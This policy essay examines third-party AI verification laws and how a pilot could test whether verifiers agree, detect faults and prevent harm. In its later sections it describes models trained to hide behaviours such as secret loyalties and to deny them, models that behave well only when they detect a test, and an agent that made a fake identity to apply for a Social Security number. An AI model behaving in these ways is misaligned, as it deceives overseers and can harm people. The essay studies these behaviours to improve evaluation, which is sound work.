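The July 2026 version of California's bill would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with the option of running voluntary pilots to test whether the standards worked. The state's chamber of commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for everything from healthcare to transport. That was a fair objection to the commission, but the final law also dropped the pilots.

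The trade association TechNet objected instead that developers would face a patchwork of conflicting "best practices", with Connecticut running a pilot and Ohio considering its own IVO bill. Both enacted laws partly address this. California's agency must accept work done for similar requirements where practicable, and Connecticut's evaluators must recommend legislation on recognising other states' verifiers where that would help. Recognition will be risky, however, if one state's targets are much weaker than another's.

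### Virginia: asking first

As introduced, Virginia's bill would have let the state's information technology agency license independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to *SB384* (2026), a summary by VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The legislature approved only a feasibility study.

An act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission on technology to assess the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, how well current safeguards work and what a framework would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether a state agency could license the verifiers. These are good questions to settle before spending money on a pilot. For example, if the risks can't be measured, no verifier can show that a model meets a target.

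The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026, but it is unclear whether it was delivered on time. A study like this can't show how verifiers or companies would behave, because it doesn't include a trial. But it has a named recipient and a deadline, and if Virginia decides not to license IVOs yet because of it, that would be useful.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a federal draft

Illinois requires large AI developers to take part, so it does not have to persuade them to join. Under SB 315, large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

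The auditor gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, reports any material departures from the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary.

But the auditor checks whether a developer follows its plan, and each developer writes its own. If the plan promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can find out whether the tests took place. A developer could still follow its plan, pass the audit and release a dangerous model if the plan sets a weak limit for what counts as dangerous.

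A federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would assess whether the developer's plan was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. The centre could discipline IVOs, refer problems to the attorney general and publish overall findings. This is closer to Hadfield's regulatory market than anything the states have enacted, because large developers couldn't opt out.

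Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, arguing that risks that once seemed abstract are now "clearly here". If that is right, waiting for a voluntary pilot to finish in 2031 could be dangerous. But a government that requires everyone to buy audits before anyone knows how to do them well may find the arrangement hard to change. Illinois could reduce that risk by studying its first audits closely, but its auditors will start without a trial period.

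### What the programmes borrow from earlier pilots

| | Connecticut | California | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Over IVOs, with no new power over models | Over IVOs only | To require audits | To license IVOs and require audits |
| Incentive to take part | A seal and limited use as evidence | Recognition and use as evidence | Legal duty | Legal duty |
| Comparison | None required | None | Only smaller developers fall outside | Only smaller developers fall outside |
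| Common measures | Each IVO proposes its own | Criteria for IVOs, but none for products | Auditing standards, but each developer writes its own plan | Standards of practice for IVOs |
| Data duties | IVOs share data and report each year | IVOs report methods, but not results | Auditors get access and the state sees full reports | IVOs get unredacted records and the centre publishes overall findings |
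| Dated decision | Evaluation by end of 2028, pilot ends in March 2031 | Criteria by January 2028, but no date for judging results | Yearly audits with no trial period | Audits twice a year with no trial period |

Connecticut is best set up to reach a decision, because its pilot expires unless the legislature acts. Illinois will probably get better data, since developers with embarrassing results can't opt out. Connecticut's evaluators have to review what other states are doing, so if Illinois's first audit summaries appear before the end of 2028, the evaluators could compare the findings of Illinois's compulsory audits with those of Connecticut's voluntary verification.

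Comparing harm in Connecticut with harm in a state without a programme won't show the effect of verification, because developers usually sell the same model across the country. If an independent verification organisation in Connecticut persuaded a developer to fix a dangerous fault, users in Ohio would get the corrected model too, and the two states would look equally safe.

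## How a pilot could test whether AI verification works

A pilot has to test the verifiers more directly, because comparing states can't show whether verification works. It could try to find out whether different verifiers reach the same result on the same model, whether they detect faults known to be present, and whether verified models cause less harm in use.

A pilot needs to measure agreement between verifiers, fault detection and harm prevention separately, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Five verifiers could agree perfectly because they all use the same weak test. A verifier could detect every known fault and still prevent no harm if developers ignored its findings or the harm came from something it hadn't tested.

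| Question | Data | Sample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do verifiers agree? | Each verifier's measurements and verdicts on identical models | All the verifiers and 10 to 30 models | Two to four months |
| Do they detect known faults? | Verdicts on models with planted faults and on similar models without them | About 30 faulty models for each kind of fault, and as many without | Six months to a year |
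| Do verified models cause less harm? | Incidents and amount of use, for verified and unverified models | Hundreds of models in each group | Several years |

The samples and times in the table are illustrative.

### How other fields check their laboratories

American medical laboratories must pass proficiency tests, in which an outside organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades their answers. According to CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a guide from the federal agency that oversees these laboratories, a laboratory usually gets five samples for each kind of test, three times a year. It must treat them like patients' samples, with the same staff, equipment and number of repeats. It can't discuss its results with another laboratory before the deadline, and it can lose its certificate if it sends the samples elsewhere. In tests for the bacteria that cause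 tuberculosis, for example, the federal rules on eCFR treat a score below 80% as unsatisfactory. A laboratory that fails repeatedly may have to stop offering the test until it passes twice in a row.

A test's results depend heavily on which samples the organiser chooses and how it scores the answers. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines tests for firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets to judge whether the same gun fired them. Error rates on the main commercial tests are usually 1% or less, and the president of the company that runs them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

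In 2023 the company set a harder test. Examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. On the three difficult bullets, 19% of the answers were false matches. Including the fourth bullet, which was easy to rule out, lowers the figure to 14%. About half the answers on the difficult bullets were "inconclusive", and 37% of the rest were false matches. An AI verifier will sometimes be unable to reach a verdict too, so a pilot's organisers need to decide before the test how to count inconclusive results.

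The pilot's organisers also need to know the right answers. When medical laboratories don't reach a consensus on a test sample, the organiser may leave it ungraded and give every laboratory an artificial score of 100%. Grading AI verifiers by consensus would penalise a verifier that found something the others had missed, though organisers might still choose it because nobody knows exactly how safe a real model is.

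Laboratories may also take more care when they know they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse a customer's sample only once. Blind samples avoid this because they look like ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on blind samples than on samples they knew were tests. However, *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) found that most of the differences between blind and open results in blood lead tests were too small to matter to patients.

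Houston's forensic laboratory has made blind testing routine. From 2015 to 2018 its quality staff submitted 973 samples disguised as police evidence, and analysts recognised only 51 of them as tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that the laboratory's firearms examiners made no false matches or false exclusions in 51 blind cases. But when two items came from different guns, the examiners said so only 26% of the time and otherwise answered "inconclusive", which the laboratory counted as satisfactory. An AI verifier could likewise avoid errors without being very informative, by declining to give a verdict on every difficult model.

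### Why AI evaluators get different results

National AI institutes have already run something close to a proficiency test on themselves. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The institutes compared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the model's answer and how long an answer could be. After they fixed this, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

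On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts and scored the model at 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in America and failed in the other two countries. The institutes' teams met weekly and shared their code. Competing verifiers that keep their methods secret would find it harder to learn why their scores differ.

Scoring gets harder when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how humans and two AI judges rated whether agents had behaved safely. The AI judges disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Some passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which the humans counted as a failure. The human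 annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other.

The same exercise tested two models on hacking tasks and found that many settings made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on text from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. One model usually stopped well before the limit, and the other used its extra tokens unproductively. In AISI's cyberattack experiment, by contrast, a higher limit clearly improved performance. A more capable model can presumably do more with extra tokens, so a verifier has to check its settings again for each model.

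Faulty test environments were another problem. Signs of bugs such as missing files appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but a verifier with a broken environment might conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when it can.

Even one evaluator may not get the same answer twice. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI judge regraded identical responses under the same conditions. The total score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. That is tolerable if a verifier relies on an average, but not if it fails a model over a single dangerous reply. If two verifiers disagree on 25% of replies, most of that disagreement could be chance, so a pilot needs each verifier to repeat some of its own assessments.

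Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested six models, the effect of scaffolds on safety scores varied by benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the choice among four scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than the choice among three models, but both effects were small and the study used only 15 tasks for each combination.

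*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence from 22 agent benchmarks. It estimates how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve this. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark approaches *M* ÷ (*M* + *S*/*n*). Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *S* is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If *M* and *S* are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with two scaffolds or 0.83 with five. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most 0.10.

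A verifier's verdict on safety may be more stable than these rankings of ability, or less stable. But the result is a good reason for verifiers to say whether a verdict covers a model or one product built on it.

Evaluators are starting to agree on methods. The renamed International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria when comparing models and checking automated scores against human judgement, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. The guide does not cover agents or attempts to break a model's safeguards, which many verifiers will need to test. Britain's AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network will pay particular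 attention to agents next.

### Planting faults

To measure how well verification detects faults, the organisers need models whose faults they already know. Researchers can already make such models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it when asked. An AI agent with a set of auditing tools then investigated the models.

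The audits' success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder still. A verifier's detection rate therefore applies to a particular kind of planted fault, and could be quite different for faults that arise by accident. The organisers could partly check this by including old versions of real products whose faults were discovered later, as long as the verifiers didn't already know about those faults.

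Some of these tests could also be blind. A small company could pose as an ordinary customer and submit a faulty chatbot built on a freely available model. This is harder with the most advanced models because so few companies make them, but a developer could agree to submit an altered version of its own model without telling the verifier.

### How AI models differ from blood samples

**Updates.** An update can make a verdict on a model out of date, but the old verdict is still good evidence about the verifier. For the first two questions, developers only have to keep the tested version available until every verifier has finished. The organisers could also have verifiers fully reassess a few updated models, then count how many verdicts change.

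The AI judges that verifiers use get replaced too. *CARE-MH* (2026), which covers tests of mental health chatbots, found that replacing retired judges with newer ones substantially changed the scores of identical responses. If a verifier switched judges halfway through a pilot, the models it was testing could seem to improve or get worse even if they hadn't changed.

**Access.** A laboratory can usually run any test it likes on a blood sample, but an AI verifier sees only what the developer allows. One verifier might only be able to send prompts, while another could read the model's reasoning or examine its internal workings. The organisers should give all verifiers the same access when testing whether they reach the same conclusions, but could vary it when testing how well they detect planted faults. If verifiers found 50% of the faults with prompts alone and 80% with deeper access, the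 state would know how much the extra access improved detection.

An AI model may notice that it is being tested, just as a laboratory may notice that a sample is a test. In the joint exercise, one agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation and warning against doing this irresponsibly. Recognising the test may have made that agent look more dangerous than it would be in real use. The opposite error is worse, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then cause harm. The organisers could plant this fault in a model and see which verifiers find it. They could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its real conversations, if the developer and privacy law allow it.

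METR's OpenAI investigation (2026) used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied. At that price, five verifiers each assessing ten models would need $20 million in credits. Ordinary assessments should be much cheaper, but a pilot would still have to economise. In the joint exercise, uncertainty about success rates stopped falling after about five attempts at each task, so paying for ten would have been wasteful. Hardy and colleagues estimate that allocating tests better across benchmarks could cut the cost of ranking models by up to 83%.

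### Five verifiers and ten models

Suppose, for illustration, that five verifiers each assess the same ten models. The organisers have planted a fault in each of models 1 to 4 and know of none in the other six.

| Model | Planted fault | Verifiers that failed it | Pairs of verifiers that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
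| 4 | Yes | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 5 to 8 | No | 0 of 5 for each | 10 of 10 for each |
| 9 | No | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 | No | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 |

Five verifiers make ten pairs for each model. When four verifiers fail a model and one passes it, the six pairs among those four agree. Over all ten models, 76 of the 100 pairs agree.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The verifiers gave 16 fails and 34 passes, or 32% and 68%. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, two verifiers would agree 0.32² + 0.68² = 56% of the time. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.76 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.45. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so these verifiers agree only moderately.

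Verifiers failed models with a planted fault in 13 of 20 verdicts, a detection rate of 65%. They also failed models without a planted fault in 3 of 30 verdicts, a false alarm rate of 10%. The organisers need both rates, because a verifier that failed every model would detect every fault. Model 10 might have a real fault that nobody planted, so the organisers should examine it closely before calling its two fails mistakes.

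Agreement between verifiers isn't enough. Most pairs agreed about Model 4, but they were all wrong, and grading by consensus would have marked down the only verifier that found the fault.

If verifiers set their own targets, as Connecticut allows, they may also disagree because their pass marks differ. The organisers can check for this by collecting the verifiers' measurements and applying one pass mark to all of them.

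With these two rates, a state can estimate how much a pass lowers the chance that a model is faulty. Suppose 10 of every 100 models on the market have a fault like the planted ones. The verifiers would pass 3.5 of those 10, on average, and 81 of the other 90. About 4% of the models that passed would be faulty, compared with 10% of all models. Customers who chose a model with the seal would be less likely to get a faulty one, but the seal would not be a guarantee.

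Four faulty models are too few to judge any one verifier. A verifier that misses half of all such faults would have a 6% chance of catching all four. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10%, a verifier would have to catch 29 in a row. Publishing a ranking of the five verifiers would therefore be a mistake. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) warns that readers of small AI evaluations remember the ranking, which is the result the sample supports least.

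### Why harm takes longer to measure

Suppose the programme has verified 50 models and none of them causes a serious incident in its first year. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to driverless cars, the true incident rate could still be about 3 ÷ 50, or 6% a year.

The evaluators also need a comparison group of unverified models. If verification cut the yearly rate from 6% to 3%, they would need about 750 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a selection effect could still distort the result.

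A short pilot can answer the first two questions sooner because its organisers control how many faulty models the verifiers see. They can hand out 30 at once, but they have to wait for real incidents to happen and be reported. Connecticut's evaluators may have only three months of use to study. If the verifiers took such a test during that time, the evaluators could get a good estimate of agreement and a rough one of detection.

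Evaluators could answer the third question sooner by counting something more common than serious incidents, such as dangerous replies in a random sample of real conversations. One chatbot may have thousands of conversations a day, so a difference could show up within months. But developers hold the records of those conversations, and many dangerous replies never lead to an injury.
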